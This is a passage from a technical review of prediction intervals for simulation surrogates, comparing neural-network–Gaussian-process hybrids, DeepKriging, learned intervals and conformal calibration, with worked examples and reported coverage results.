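| Standard deviation of the network's error | Actual standard deviation at the midpoint | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
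|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 71% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 42% |
| 2 | 2.08 | 22% |

The intervals can thus be too wide as well as too narrow. At a covariate with thousands of close neighbours, the network averages over many runs and may be more accurate than ten replications, so the stated noise is too large. Most test covariates in a random split are like this, so an analyst who checks coverage on one could find the intervals conservative, then encounter the cases in the bottom rows of the table when using the network.

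Overfitting, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper, would make the intervals at new covariates too narrow even inside the training range. If the trend network follows the training covariates too closely, the gaps $\mathbf{r}_i$ become artificially small and the likelihood favours a small $\tau^2$.

### Putting the covariate into the kernel

A related model from the same group does let covariates affect the variance. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Gaussian Process Bandits with Neural Networks*, study a program that sees a covariate in each round, chooses a decision and receives a noisy reward. They write the mean reward as

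$$f(x;z) = \mathbf{w}(z)^\top\mathbf{p}(x)$$

where a network returns the $m$ features $\mathbf{w}(z)$ and $\mathbf{p}(x)$ is a list of $m$ correlated GPs over decisions. The result is a single GP over decisions and covariates together, with covariance $\mathbf{w}(z)^\top P(x,x')\,\mathbf{w}(z')$, where $P(x,x')$ is the covariance matrix between $\mathbf{p}(x)$ and $\mathbf{p}(x')$. A run at one covariate now counts as evidence about another to the extent that their features are similar, much as in a deep kernel. No network has to invent averages for a covariate without runs.

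This only partly repairs the missing distance, because the model now measures distance between features. It treats two covariates with the same features as identical, however different they are. The number of features also limits how much uncertainty the model can represent. With $m$ features, $m$ noise-free runs of a decision at covariates with linearly independent feature vectors determine $p(x)$, and the model then gives that decision zero variance at every covariate. With $m=1$, a single noise-free run is enough if the feature is nonzero there.

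Both the variance and the paper's main theorem, which bounds the total reward lost by not choosing the best decision, also assume that the network is exact. In the supplement, Zhang and colleagues allow for the network's error by increasing the multiplier on the standard deviation in round $t$ by an amount proportional to $e_t\sqrt t$, where $e_t$ is an upper limit on the error of any feature at any covariate. As with the norm bound $B$, the user has to supply this limit and cannot verify it from the data. They report that the widened version does not always do better, because it is overly conservative. The new bound on the lost reward also contains a term that grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, so it no longer implies that the average loss per round goes to zero.

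No published study appears to have measured how often the intervals from network-supplied stochastic kriging contain the true response at covariates unlike the training ones. The 2021 experiment scored decisions on covariates from the training grid, and the bandit paper studies lost reward. The abstract of *Machine Learning-Assisted Stochastic Kriging Metamodel for Offline Simulation Online Application* reports an advantage over other approaches in numerical experiments but does not mention covariates outside the training range. The newsvendor problem would be a convenient first test because its expected profit has an exact formula. An analyst could train on mean demands from 8 to 12, test on those from 12 to 13, and count how often the intervals miss the exact expected profit.

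## How else can a neural network be joined to a Gaussian process?

When networks supply the parameters of stochastic kriging, they also have to supply the observations at a new covariate, and the variance leaves out the networks' errors there. Other methods keep real observations in the variance formula. In these, the network can make the prediction while a GP models its errors, compute the features that a GP takes as inputs, or multiply a GP by its output. DeepKriging, despite its name, has no GP variance and gets its intervals in other ways.

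### A GP on the network's errors

Geostatisticians have long used a network to capture the broad pattern in a map and kriging to predict what the network leaves over. They call this neural network residual kriging. If $\hat y(x)$ is the network's prediction and $\mathbf{r}$ holds the residuals $y_i-\hat y(x_i)$, the corrected prediction and its variance are

$$m(x) = \hat y(x) + \mathbf{k}^\top(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{r}, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

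An interval for a single new output also needs the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$.

These are the formulas of universal kriging with the network as the trend, but without the variance term for error in the estimated trend. In the two-run example, a straight-line mean gave a standard deviation of 3.37 at $x=4$. If a network has learned the same line, which passes through both runs, its residuals are zero. An engineer who estimates the kernel variance from them gets zero, so every interval has zero width. A looser fit makes the problem milder. With residuals of −0.1 and 0.2 and a length-scale of 1, the estimated amplitude $\sigma_f$ is 0.24, so the standard deviation never exceeds 0.24, however far $x$ is from the runs and however wrong the network is there.

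Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation*, fit a GP to the errors of a network that someone has already trained. Their kernel compares the network's outputs as well as its inputs:

$$k\big((x,\hat y),(x',\hat y')\big) = \sigma_{in}^2\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell_{in}^2}\right) + \sigma_{out}^2\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat y-\hat y')^2}{2\ell_{out}^2}\right)$$

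The sum behaves like two independent GPs added together. The first contributes its full variance $\sigma_{in}^2$ at an input far from all the data, even if the network's output there is ordinary. The second contributes $\sigma_{out}^2$ when the network returns an extreme value, even if the input is familiar. Qiu and colleagues expect this to give some protection against an adversary who changes the output by making tiny changes to the input. The protection depends on the new output being unusual, because an ordinary one would raise neither term. They also observe that fitting usually gives the less useful term a smaller variance. If distance between inputs is a poor guide to the errors, $\sigma_{in}^2$ shrinks, and the interval hardly widens at unfamiliar inputs.

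In their largest test, Qiu and colleagues used about 172,000 images and a published network that estimates age from a photograph. The GP cut the network's average error from 7.43 to 6.35 years. The 68% intervals contained 75% of the true ages, the 90% intervals 91% and the 95% intervals 94%. The two narrower intervals contained too many of the ages and the widest slightly too few, which suggests that the errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution. A sparse GP that predicted age directly was wrong by 36 years on average, yet its 95% intervals contained 99% of the ages because it treated nearly all the variation as noise.

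The network improves the GP's variance estimates by removing structure that the GP would otherwise treat as noise. On a set of CT scans with nearly 400 input features, the estimated noise variance was 2,712 for the sparse GP alone and 1.02 for the GP fitted to the network's errors.

The method works poorly if the network fits the training data too closely, and Qiu and colleagues point out that a network with zero training error leaves the GP nothing to learn from. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Refinement of Adaptive Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Yu, Zhang and Meng (2026) therefore fit the GP to residuals from held-out points. Their network predicts the energy of a hydrogen atom meeting a hydrogen molecule from the positions of the atoms. In each round, a program scores candidate positions by the GP's standard deviation, multiplied by 0.2 where the predicted energy is too high to matter much.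 It then picks 1,000 new points at random from those with the highest scores.

Yu and colleagues warn that the standard deviations can collapse to nearly the same value everywhere, so that the choice of points becomes almost random. Their program then replaces the GP's standard deviation with

$$\sigma_{spatial}(x) = s_r\,(0.15 + 0.85\,\eta(x))$$

where $s_r$ is the root mean square of the held-out residuals. The quantity $\eta$ measures the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point, divided by the 95th percentile of such distances among the candidates and capped at 1. Even without a collapse, the program adds $(0.35\,\sigma_{spatial})^2$ to the GP's variance. This makes the uncertainty depend on distance again, but because of the cap $\sigma_{spatial}$ never exceeds $s_r$, the typical error on familiar points. It can rank candidates for the next simulation, but it does not limit the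 error far from the data.

### A GP on the network's features

In deep kernel learning, the network turns each input into a list of features $g(x)$, and a standard kernel compares the features instead of the raw inputs. Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Kernel Learning*, use

$$k_{deep}(x,x') = k\big(g(x),\,g(x')\big), \qquad s^2(x) = k_{deep}(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_{deep}^\top(K_{deep}+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_{deep}$$

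and train the network's weights together with the kernel parameters by maximizing the GP likelihood. The variance grows with distance between features. This is an advantage for images or for inputs with hundreds of variables, where the raw distance between two cases often has little to do with how similar their outputs are.

The drawback is that the likelihood depends on the network only through the features of the training inputs. In the earlier example of two runs, with outputs of 1 at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=1$, a mean of zero and one feature with a length-scale of 1, the likelihood is highest when the features of the two runs are 0.67 apart and the kernel variance is 2.5. Any network that places the runs that far apart fits equally well, wherever it places $x=0.5$.

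| Feature at $x=0.5$ | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at $x=0$ | 1.00 | 0 |
| Halfway between the two runs | 1.58 | 0.12 |
| Far from both runs | 0.00 | 1.58 |

Ordinary kriging always places $x=0.5$ halfway between the runs, but in a deep kernel its position depends on the network's architecture and training. More runs constrain the features only near those runs. Farther away, the network can give unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, which is called feature collapse.

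The 2015 experiments compared prediction error and running time on standard regression data sets, training on 90% of each set and testing on the rest, but did not evaluate prediction intervals. On 40,000 cases from a simulated robot arm, the root mean squared error was 0.34 for an approximate GP with a squared-exponential kernel, 0.11 for a network and 0.05 for a GP with the same kind of kernel applied to network features. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (*Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, 2016) used inducing points to train such models in small batches, on up to 6 million airline records, and extended them to classification.

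### A GP as the output layer of a large surrogate

The same idea now serves surrogates that predict an entire physical field. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, work at the chip maker NVIDIA and study surrogates for computer-aided engineering (CAE). Their network receives the surface of a car as a mesh and predicts the air pressure and three components of friction at each mesh point. They replace its last layer with four GPs, one for each output, which take the network's features $h$ at that point as inputs. The total variance has two parts:

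$$\sigma^2_{total}(x) = \underbrace{k(h,h) - \mathbf{k}_u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}(K_{uu}-S)K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_u}_{\text{function variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2_{res}(h)}_{\text{residual variance}}$$

The function variance is calculated with the earlier formula for inducing points, using distances between features. A small second network computes the residual variance from the same features. The residual variance could represent noise in a noisy simulator, but the car simulations are deterministic, and Tangsali and colleagues interpret it as the size of the surrogate's remaining errors.

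Tangsali and colleagues trained on 3,252 fastback cars, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested on 100 other fastbacks. The 95% intervals contained 90.0% of the true values. The researchers then used 100 further fastbacks to find a scale factor for each output, between 1.19 and 1.40, and multiplied the standard deviations by it. This raised coverage on the test cars to 94.9%.

The GP contributed little to these intervals. Its average standard deviation was 0.89, compared with 9.35 for the total, so it accounted for about 1% of the variance. If the GP's standard deviation tripled for an unusual car, the total standard deviation would grow by less than 4%. This is probably partly because the model treats the mesh points as separate observations, so one car counts as many observations even though the errors at its points are related. The function variance was still somewhat informative.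 Its rank correlation with the error within each fastback was 0.61, compared with 0.73 for the total.

Drag is a sum over the whole surface, so its variance depends on how the errors at different points vary together, as well as on the variance at each point. The GP layer does not output these covariances, so Tangsali and colleagues had to treat the errors as independent, which lets them cancel. Each network in an ensemble of five predicts a whole surface, so they could include the dependence there, and this multiplied the standard deviation of the drag by 15 to 22.

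A second test, on car crashes, used far fewer simulations. The inputs were the thicknesses of 33 parts, each varied by up to 20%, and the network predicted how far points on the car's body move. With 135 training runs and seven test runs, nominal 95% intervals had 78% coverage when built from the total variance and 55% when built from the function variance alone. The function variance was slightly larger where the errors were smaller, with a rank correlation of −0.10. In two of the seven test runs, the car's rebound dominated the motion, and the error at the points engineers care about was 3.5 times as large as in the other five. The standard deviation was almost the same in both groups. All the thicknesses lay within the sampled range, so distance from the data could give little warning.

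### A network that multiplies GPs

In the model of *Contextual Gaussian Process Bandits with Neural Networks*, described earlier, a network's outputs $\mathbf{w}(z)$ weight the GPs $\mathbf{p}(x)$. After several rounds with decisions $x_i$ and covariates $z_i$, the variance of the mean reward is

$$s^2(x;z) = \mathbf{w}(z)^\top P(x,x)\,\mathbf{w}(z) - \mathbf{c}^\top(C+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{c}, \qquad c_i = \mathbf{w}(z)^\top P(x,x_i)\,\mathbf{w}(z_i)$$

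Here $P$ is again the covariance of the GPs, $\mathbf{c}$ is the vector of covariances between the new reward and the earlier ones, and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the earlier rewards. The network's weights appear in every term, and the formula treats them as exact.

With a single weight, the prediction and the standard deviation are both proportional to $w(z)$. Suppose the two familiar runs took place at a covariate with weight 1, and the prediction midway between them is 1.65 with a standard deviation of 0.17. These become 4.94 and 0.52 at a covariate with weight 3, and 0.165 and 0.017 at one with weight 0.1. The ratio of the standard deviation to the prediction is therefore the same at every covariate, including those the network was not trained on. If the true weight at the last covariate is 1 instead of 0.1, the prediction is too low by about 85 standard deviations.

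More weights make the model more flexible, and the paper suggests a number that grows slowly with the dimensions of $x$ and $z$, such as seven weights for fifteen covariate dimensions and five decision dimensions. The theoretical limit on the lost reward depends on the number of weights but not on the number of covariate dimensions, which the paper presents as an advantage over a GP on covariates and decisions together. But the limit is this low because the model assumes that the covariate matters only through a few known weights, and this assumption can also make the intervals too narrow.

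One experiment simulated a queue whose manager sets a service rate and a price in each period. The number of arriving customers depended on the whole history of a covariate, such as the weather, so the weights came from a network designed for sequences. The method chose the decision with the highest sum of the prediction and a multiple of the standard deviation. Over 15 repetitions, it earned more than GPs with hand-chosen kernels for the covariate, including one made for time series. The paper measured reward, not coverage, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about the intervals.

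### Spatial basis functions and DeepKriging

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepKriging*, predict values on a map, such as air pollution, with an ordinary network. They first turn each location into thousands of numbers. Each number is the height at that location of a bump centred on a grid point:

$$\phi(d) = \tfrac13(1-d)^6(35d^2+18d+3)\ \text{ for } d\le 1, \qquad \phi(d) = 0\ \text{ for } d>1$$

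where $d$ is the distance to the centre divided by 2.5 times the grid spacing. Four grids, from 10 by 10 to 73 by 73, give 7,159 bumps. The network takes these numbers, along with any covariates, and returns a prediction. With a single linear layer, the model reduces to a low-rank form of kriging. With more layers, it can be nonlinear in the observations, which suits skewed data such as pollution levels, for which Chen and colleagues consider the kriging variance often too optimistic.

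The trained network is a fixed function with no variance, so the interval has to come from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues proposed having the network predict a distribution, given as probabilities for a set of ranges. The resulting interval can be wide where pollution is high, whereas the kriging variance for a fixed kernel does not depend on the observed values. But someone has to choose the thresholds between the ranges, and Nag, Sun and Reich (2024) report in *Bivariate DeepKriging for Large-scale Spatial Interpolation of Wind Fields* that this choice changes the results drastically.

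The alternative is the bootstrap, which *Exploring the Efficacy of Statistical and Deep Learning Methods for Large Spatial Datasets* (2023) describes as the source of DeepKriging's intervals. An analyst draws $B$ new data sets from the original one, trains a network on each, and computes

$$s^2(x) = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(f_b(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2 + \hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

where $f_b$ is the $b$-th network, $\bar f$ is the average of the networks, and $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is an estimate of the noise variance. This is the usual general form, and versions differ in the details. Nag and colleagues combine the bootstrap with an ensemble of networks and apply their method to wind at 506,771 locations in the Middle East. They report better predictions than kriging for pairs of variables, and computation about 20 times faster. The abstract gives no coverage figures.

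The bootstrap variance measures disagreement among networks, so it misses any error they share. A resample of a dense map leaves out about 37% of the locations, but most of these have close neighbours in the resample. The networks may therefore agree closely even where they are all wrong.

Far enough outside the map, the bumps no longer distinguish one location from another. If the coarsest grid spans the map with ten points per side, its bumps reach 28% of the map's width beyond the edge, and those of the finer grids reach less far. Further out, every bump is zero, so if the covariates do not change, the network returns the same prediction for every location, and neither the bootstrap interval nor the predicted distribution can widen with distance.

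### What each variance depends on

| Construction | What the variance depends on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| GP on the network's errors | Distance between inputs, and between outputs in the method of Qiu and colleagues; size of the residuals used for fitting | Larger network errors beyond the data |
| Deep kernel | Distance between learned features | Differences between inputs that the features leave out |
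| GP output layer | Distance between features and inducing points, plus a learned residual variance | The same differences, and errors larger than the residual variance predicts |
| Network-weighted GPs | The network's weights at the covariate, and earlier runs | Errors in the weights |
| DeepKriging with bootstrap | Disagreement among retrained networks, plus noise | Errors that all the networks share |
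| DeepKriging with a predicted distribution | The probabilities the network gives at the location | Whether the location is unlike the data |

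## How do these intervals compare with intervals learned or calibrated on data?

Most of the intervals so far take their width from a kernel or a noise model and can be wrong when that model is wrong. An engineer can instead set the width from observed outputs. One way is to train a neural network to output the interval's endpoints. Another is conformal prediction, which measures a surrogate's errors on held-out runs and sets the width from those errors. Neither method requires a GP, but both require the new inputs to resemble the old ones.

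### Training a network on the interval itself

Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Neural Predictive Intervals for Simulation Metamodeling*, train a network with two outputs, the lower end $L(x)$ and the upper end $U(x)$. Ideally it would solve

$$\min_{L,U}\ E[U(X)-L(X)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(L(X)\le Y\le U(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $X$ is a random input from a distribution the engineer chooses, such as a uniform one over the region of interest, and $Y$ is the output of one run at $X$. The method does not assume a kernel or normal noise, and it works without replications.

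Training minimizes the average width plus $\lambda$ times the share of outputs outside their intervals, so a larger $\lambda$ gives wider intervals. That share does not change when an interval's endpoint moves slightly without crossing an output, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. In *Prediction Intervals for Simulation Metamodeling*, Lam and Zhang therefore replace it with a smooth approximation. *A prediction interval method for uncertainty quantification of regression models* avoids a special loss by training a separate network for each endpoint.

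The objective also affects where the misses occur. Suppose two inputs are equally likely, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 at one and 4 at the other. Intervals with 95% coverage at each input have an average width of 9.8. The narrowest intervals with 95% coverage on average have a width of 9.3, but they contain 98.4% of outputs at the quiet input and 91.6% at the noisy one. Extra width adds less coverage where the noise is larger, so the narrowest intervals are shorter there than intervals with 95% coverage at each input.

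### Choosing among candidate networks

Nobody knows beforehand which $\lambda$ gives 95% coverage, so the engineer trains several networks with different values and compares them on held-out data. The obvious rule is to take the narrowest one whose held-out coverage is at least 95%. But if a network's held-out coverage is exactly 95%, its true coverage is below 95% about half the time. Lam and Zhang add a safety margin and accept network $j$ only if

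$$\widehat{CR}_j \ge 1-\alpha+\frac{q\,\hat\sigma_j}{\sqrt{n_v}}$$

where $\widehat{CR}_j$ is its held-out coverage, $n_v$ is the number of validation inputs, and $\hat\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation, across those inputs, of the share of outputs covered. The factor $q$ grows with the number of candidates, because a larger set is more likely to include one that looks good by luck. With 400 validation inputs, one output at each and 95% confidence, a single candidate needs a held-out coverage of about 96.5%. Each of ten candidates with independent errors would need about 97.1%.

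Lam and Zhang prove that the chosen network reaches the target coverage with at least the stated confidence, minus an error term that shrinks only as roughly the inverse sixth root of the number of validation inputs. For data sets as small as theirs, the main part of that term exceeds 1 before multiplication by an unspecified constant. Unless the constant is small, the theorem gives no useful probability, and the experiments are better evidence.

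The strongest guarantee would be 95% coverage at every input. Lam and Zhang's validation step aims for 95% coverage on average over inputs, for the engineer's particular intervals. Conformal prediction usually guarantees 95% coverage on average over both the inputs and the data sets she might have collected.

### Two simulators, compared with stochastic kriging

In the 2022 paper, Lam and Zhang tested their method on simulators of a single-server queue, with loads from 0.3 to 0.9, and a computer network with four processing nodes and four channels. The network simulator's input is the average message length (200 to 600 bits), and its output is the average delay of the first 30 messages. They gave each method either many runs at a few inputs or five runs at many inputs. They then tested on 50 new inputs drawn from the same range, running the simulator 100 times at each.

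They repeated every experiment 50 times. Each cell gives the share of repetitions in which test coverage reached 95%, followed by the average interval width (in milliseconds for the network).

| Simulator and runs | Stochastic kriging | Split conformal | Learned, no margin | Learned, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue, 7 inputs × 50 | 100%, 9.84 | 70%, 8.89 | 66%, 3.98 | 98%, 4.75 |
| Queue, 31 inputs × 5 | 100%, 10.46 | 84%, 9.61 | 62%, 4.04 | 96%, 4.59 |
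| Network, 11 inputs × 50 | 100%, 8.14 | 88%, 8.84 | 80%, 6.05 | 100%, 6.52 |
| Network, 41 inputs × 5 | 100%, 7.93 | 78%, 7.67 | 52%, 5.82 | 98%, 6.32 |

The percentages are the share of repetitions in which a method's intervals covered at least 95% of the test data. The paper does not report the coverage itself. A method with a true coverage of exactly 95% would reach 95% on the test data in only about half of the repetitions, so this measure favours cautious methods. It therefore favours the learned intervals with a margin, which are designed to meet this criterion, and penalizes split conformal prediction, which is not.

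Stochastic kriging reached the target coverage every time. Its intervals were about 25% wider than the learned ones for the network and more than twice as wide for the queue. Its assumptions suit the network better, because an average over 30 messages is probably closer to normal than the queue's output. The queue's noise is skewed, and at a low load a symmetric normal interval can extend below zero, even though the output can't be negative.

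Two details weaken the comparison. Both papers print the variance of stochastic kriging with a plus sign where the formula has a minus sign. If the code contained the same error, the variance near the data would be about twice the process variance instead of close to zero, and the wide intervals would be weak evidence about stochastic kriging. Lam and Zhang also describe the queue's output as a steady-state number of customers with a geometric distribution, which is doubtful because no intervals with an average width below about 6.5 could contain 95% of such counts. The simulated outputs must have varied less, perhaps because each was an average over time.

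The 2021 version used only the queue. With five runs at each of about 40 loads from 0.22 to 0.98, stochastic kriging reached the target in 98% of repetitions, with an average interval width of 10.37. The learned intervals with a margin reached it in 90%, with an average width of 4.26. Neighbouring loads were so close together that the covariance matrix was sometimes nearly singular. Lam and Zhang restarted the experiment when this happened, so the 98% excludes these failures.

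### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction can put an interval around the predictions of any surrogate. The engineer

1. divides the runs at random into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ runs,
2. fits the surrogate to the training set only,
3. computes the absolute error $|y_i-m(x_i)|$ for each calibration run,
4. sorts these errors and takes $q$, the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ from the smallest, and
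5. reports $m(x)\pm q$ at any new input.

Suppose nine calibration runs have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.0, and the engineer wants 80% intervals. The position is $0.8\times10 = 8$, so $q$ is the eighth smallest error, 1.1. If the surrogate predicts 7 at a new input, the interval is 5.9 to 8.1.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% probability of being among the first eight and lying inside the interval. The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but the guarantee holds however poor the surrogate is. Even a surrogate that always predicts zero gets 80% coverage, though its intervals are very wide.

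Nine calibration runs are too few for a 95% interval. Its width would be set by the tenth-smallest of nine errors, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite interval needs at least 19 calibration runs, which would leave one of the 20 tidal runs for fitting the surrogate.

The 95% coverage is also an average over calibration sets. With 19 calibration runs, the true coverage falls below 90% for about 14% of sets. With 100 runs, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. In tests on four physical simulations, *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) reports coverage between 87% and 96% for a 90% target, with 9 to 100 calibration runs. The number of runs mainly affected the width of the intervals.

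The engineer cannot save runs by calibrating the intervals on training errors, because these are usually smaller than errors on new cases. According to *Online scalable Gaussian processes with conformal prediction for guaranteed coverage* (2024), calibrating this way leads to coverage below the target. In a kriging model without noise, all training errors are zero, so the intervals would have zero width.

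Lam and Zhang's version for simulators with replications has a similar problem. They hold out one output at each calibration input but train the surrogate on the other outputs there. Their proof treats the held-out errors as if they came from new inputs, but these errors leave out most of the error between design points. If the simulator has almost no noise, a surrogate that passes through the data would get intervals of almost zero width. Holding out every run at the calibration inputs avoids this.

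### Using the GP's standard deviation as the shape

Plain split conformal intervals have the same width everywhere, which suits neither a queue with uneven noise nor a kriging model with uneven gaps between runs. Okánik, Trantas and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Metamodels*, improved on this by using how the size of a metamodel's errors varies with its output. For a GP, the obvious remedy is to divide each calibration error by the standard deviation $s(x_i)$ that the GP reports there:

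$$R_i = \frac{|y_i-m(x_i)|}{s(x_i)}, \qquad \text{interval: } m(x)\pm q\,s(x)$$

where $q$ is now the value of $R_i$ in the same position of the sorted list. Suppose the standard deviations for the nine runs above are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The scaled errors, in order of size, are then 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5, so $q$ is 2.2. The interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.44 where the GP's standard deviation is 0.2, and plus or minus 2.2 where it is 1.

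An 80% normal interval would use 1.28 instead of 2.2, so the calibration errors show that the GP's standard deviations are too small by a factor of about 1.7. The GP determines how the interval's width varies across inputs, and the held-out errors set its overall scale. If the GP gets that variation wrong, average coverage is still 80%, but the intervals are too narrow at some inputs and too wide at others.

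An engineer could try to correct the shape by calculating a separate $q$ for each part of the input space. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) gives a method that interpolates between these local values. Replacing $q$ with the interpolated function loses the guarantee, so the method also divides the errors by that function and calculates a single new $q$ from the results.

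Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, extend the scaling to several outputs at once. They predict the energies of related crystals with a GP and use its full covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in the score

$$R = \sqrt{(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})}$$

The result is an ellipsoid instead of an interval. Materials scientists often need the difference between two energies, in which much of the error cancels. The ellipsoid is narrow in the directions where the GP predicts this cancellation. If the ellipsoid contains the true energies, the range of differences within it contains the true difference, so the coverage carries over. This holds for exact linear calculations, but Fisher and colleagues warn that approximations in later steps can invalidate it.

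### When there are too few runs to hold out

A slow simulator may provide too few runs for a separate calibration set. Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, faced this with a simulator of clogging in the steam generators of nuclear reactors. They leave out one run at a time, fit a GP to the rest, and calculate the scaled error $R_i$ of the missing run. This is a version of the Jackknife+ method. At a new input, each of the $n$ GPs gives its own interval

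$$m_{-i}(x)\pm R_i\,s_{-i}(x)$$

where the subscript $-i$ marks the GP fitted without run $i$. For a nominal 95% interval with 99 runs, the engineer sorts the 99 lower ends and takes the fifth smallest, then sorts the upper ends and takes the fifth largest.

Jackknife+ uses every run for both fitting and calibration, but its guarantee is weaker. A nominal 95% interval is guaranteed only 90% coverage, although its actual coverage is usually close to 95%. A more cautious variant, which starts from the lowest and highest of the $n$ predictions, restores the 95% guarantee but gives wider intervals.

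Full conformal prediction keeps the 95% guarantee without holding out runs. *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (Papadopoulos, 2023) applies it to GPs. The engineer assumes an output $z$ for the new input, adds that imaginary run to the data, and calculates the scaled leave-one-out error of every run. The interval contains the values of $z$ for which the imaginary run's error is not among the largest 5%. This would require a great many refits for most surrogates, but the calculation is efficient for a GP with a fixed kernel.

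### Calibration over the input region

Pion and Vazquez, who judge intervals by their average coverage over a region, suppose that the engineer draws inputs from a distribution $\mu$, such as a uniform one, and define coverage as

$$\text{coverage} = \mu\big(\{x : f(x)\in C(x)\}\big)$$

where $C(x)$ is the interval at $x$. If $\mu$ is uniform, this is the share of the region where the interval contains the simulator's output.

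They also test whole predictive distributions. If these are calibrated, the output lies below the predicted 10th percentile at 10% of inputs, below the predicted median at half of them, and so on. The calibration error is the largest gap between the stated and actual shares of inputs.

One of their two methods builds a conformal predictive system, which is a whole distribution made from leave-one-out errors. The errors keep their signs, and the GP's standard deviation scales them as before. For each of the $n$ runs, there is one value of the new output at which its scaled error would equal that run's error. These $n$ values divide the line into $n+1$ pieces, and the predicted probability of an output below $z$ is

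$$\hat F(z) = \frac{i+\tau}{n+1}$$

when $z$ lies above exactly $i$ of them. The number $\tau$ is random, between 0 and 1, and makes the coverage exact. The guarantee holds if the kernel parameters do not come from the same data. With 20 runs, at least one end of the 95% interval is infinite unless $\tau$ happens to lie between 0.475 and 0.525. With 39 or more runs, both ends are always finite.

Their Bayesian alternative keeps the GP's prediction but replaces the normal distribution with one whose width and tails they fit to the scaled leave-one-out errors. Because the fit is uncertain, they take a high value from the posterior distribution of the variance, which the true variance has only a 10% probability of exceeding, or 1% for extra caution. The intervals are always finite, but their coverage isn't guaranteed if the errors don't follow the fitted family of distributions.

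Pion and Vazquez compared the methods on six standard test functions, with 20 runs per input dimension and 4,000 test inputs drawn uniformly. They used a Matérn kernel with parameters estimated by maximum likelihood. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Function (inputs) | Ordinary GP | Jackknife+ | Conformal predictive system | Bayesian, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
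| Goldstein–Price (2) | 88% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Ackley (4) | 93% | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Hartmann (3) | 95% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Dixon–Price (4) | 92% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Rosenbrock (6) | 91% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Branin (2) | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97% |

The ordinary GP never failed badly here, and calibration made the most difference where the GP did worst. On the Branin function, the GP's intervals were much too wide, and Jackknife+ cut them to 58% of their width while keeping 95% coverage. On Goldstein–Price, Jackknife+ widened the intervals by 60%. Full conformal prediction was within one percentage point of Jackknife+ throughout. The conformal predictive system reduced the calibration error of the whole distribution from 0.24 to 0.14 on Branin, but raised it slightly, from 0.06 to 0.08, on Rosenbrock, where the GP was already well calibrated.

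The widths reported for the other two methods are hard to reconcile with the coverage. On Branin, the conformal predictive system's intervals are reportedly twice as wide as the GP's, yet they contain 95% of outputs while the GP's contain all of them. Pion and Vazquez call the 10% Bayesian intervals the narrowest of the well-calibrated ones, but in their results Jackknife+ intervals were narrower on all six functions, with coverage at most two percentage points lower.

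Most of the conformal intervals in the table have coverage a point or two below 95%. One reason is that the kernel parameters were estimated from the same runs as the errors, which breaks exchangeability. On a harder function, the six-input Hartmann, this noticeably reduced coverage when there were few runs but had almost no effect beyond about 120 runs. Estimating the parameters on a separate half of the data restores the guarantee but wastes runs. With 60 runs, it raised the prediction error on the Hartmann function from 0.30 to 1.03.

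### An average over new cases

All these guarantees apply to new inputs drawn in the same way as the calibration inputs. Engineers often space their runs evenly, as Bingham and colleagues did for the tidal turbine, so the design points are not random draws. Leaving out one run from an even design also leaves a larger gap around that point than there is around a typical new input, so leave-one-out errors tend to be too large.

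More importantly, as on the tidal map, intervals that are reliable on average may have all their misses where an engineer would search for the best design. Lam and Zhang acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee at a particular input, and that this could matter especially in optimization. For sequential searches, Pion and Vazquez suggest recalibrating periodically or weighting the errors to match the inputs of interest.

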